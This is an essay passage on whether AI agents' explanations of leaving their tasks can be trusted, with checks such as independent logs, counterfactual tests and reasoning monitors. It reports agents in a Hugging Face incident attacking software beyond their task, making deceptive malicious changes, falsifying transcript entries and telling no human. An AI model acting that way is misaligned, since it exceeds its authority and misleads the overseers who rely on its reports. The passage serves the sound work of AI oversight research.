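In their transcripts, agents often wrote openly that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no obvious way to reach anyone.

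METR lists serious limits to this reconstruction. The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's software without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive, which is the kind of omission the investigators were looking for.

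OpenAI also chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, though METR says the report notes any other redactions important to its conclusions. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong called the terms of access "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have editorial independence.

Reasons in a transcript also don't explain why the agents were disposed to act on them. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Even this shorter investigation was published six weeks after the attack and used about $400,000 of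 computing credits from OpenAI. Such investigations can explain a departure afterwards, but they come too late to help someone decide whether to stop it.

### Checks that don't rely on the agent's account

**Independent logs.** Supervisors can use a record that the agent can't edit to catch misreports. For example, the times in the log would show that the drone wrongly blamed the smoke. The Hugging Face transcripts show why the agent must not be able to alter the log. To make a long log readable, Mittal and colleagues recommend grouping actions by goal and subgoal while the agent works, and flagging changes as points where the user can step in. Afterwards, they recommend supplying evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or a short replay. They haven't tested these designs.

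Comparing an agent's claims with sensor data catches false beliefs. The building-search experiments with the robot scout are the best evidence that this helps people make decisions. For coding agents, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* proposes checking each claim in a report before the user sees it. With that check, the agent with the plugin could report only that a test with a stand-in had finished in 19 milliseconds, and would list a test with the real software as still to do. The effect of this check on users' decisions is also untested.

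**Tests of the stated cause.** *Position* (2026) describes a way to check whether the reason an agent gives really drove its choice. The tester takes the factor that the agent called decisive, changes it, runs the agent again and sees whether the behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If g is the new goal, s the original situation and s′ the same situation without the stated factor, the factor's influence is

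P(g | s) − P(g | s′).

Suppose the drone turns back in 90 of 100 simulated flights with smoke and in 85 of 100 without it. The smoke then accounts for five percentage points, and something else is responsible for most of the decision. The test can mislead when two causes are each sufficient. If the low battery and the smoke would each have turned the drone back, removing the smoke changes nothing, although it was a good reason. The tester has to vary the battery as well. Designers could do this between missions, but an operator with 90 seconds probably couldn't.

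In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a language model's internal activity into words at each step of its reasoning, and train a classifier to detect where the written reasoning differs from that activity. They report that the method also works on other datasets and model designs. It might reveal misreports that would not appear in any log, but a supervisor would have to trust a second piece of software to interpret the first.

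**Training agents to report their departures.** *Position* suggests that developers could use tests of this kind for training as well as measurement. Young found that training predicts faithfulness better than model size does, which gives some reason to think this could work. Neither source covers agents that report leaving an assigned task. An agent rewarded for reports that sound candid may learn only to sound candid, so it would be safer to base the reward on comparing each report with an independent log. The behavior of the Hugging Face agents suggests that a simpler first step would be to give agents an obvious way to contact a person and instructions to use it.

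### What an unfaithful explanation is still worth

Explanations that fail these tests can still be worth reading, because whether a departure is warranted doesn't depend on the agent's motive. If a drone turns back because its battery is low but reports smoke over the drop-off as the reason, the operator may still be right to accept the return if there really is smoke. The message also gives the operator a specific claim to check.

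A model's written reasoning can be informative even when it is incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 METR post whose title claims that the chain of thought "may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'". One reason to expect this is that a long task may require a model to write down intermediate steps, whereas it can follow a planted hint without working anything out. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI credits monitoring of this reasoning with helping its researchers reduce misbehaviour. At Hugging Face, much of the evidence against the agents came from their own words.

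An agent's reasoning is stronger evidence when it contains an admission than when it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that one departure in ten is unwarranted, and that an agent admits to a problem in its reasoning in 20% of unwarranted departures and 1% of warranted ones. An admission then raises the chance that the departure is unwarranted from 10% to 69%, while the absence of one lowers it only to about 8%. So a supervisor should act on an admission but take almost no reassurance from its absence.

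The real reason also matters for later flights, because the weak battery will turn the drone back on a clear day too. Based on Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's result, reports may be least informative after large departures.

The admissions may become rarer. Astra's design passes information repeatedly through the same layers of the network. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes safety researchers who fear that other companies will take the technique further, until no human can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping that reasoning readable.
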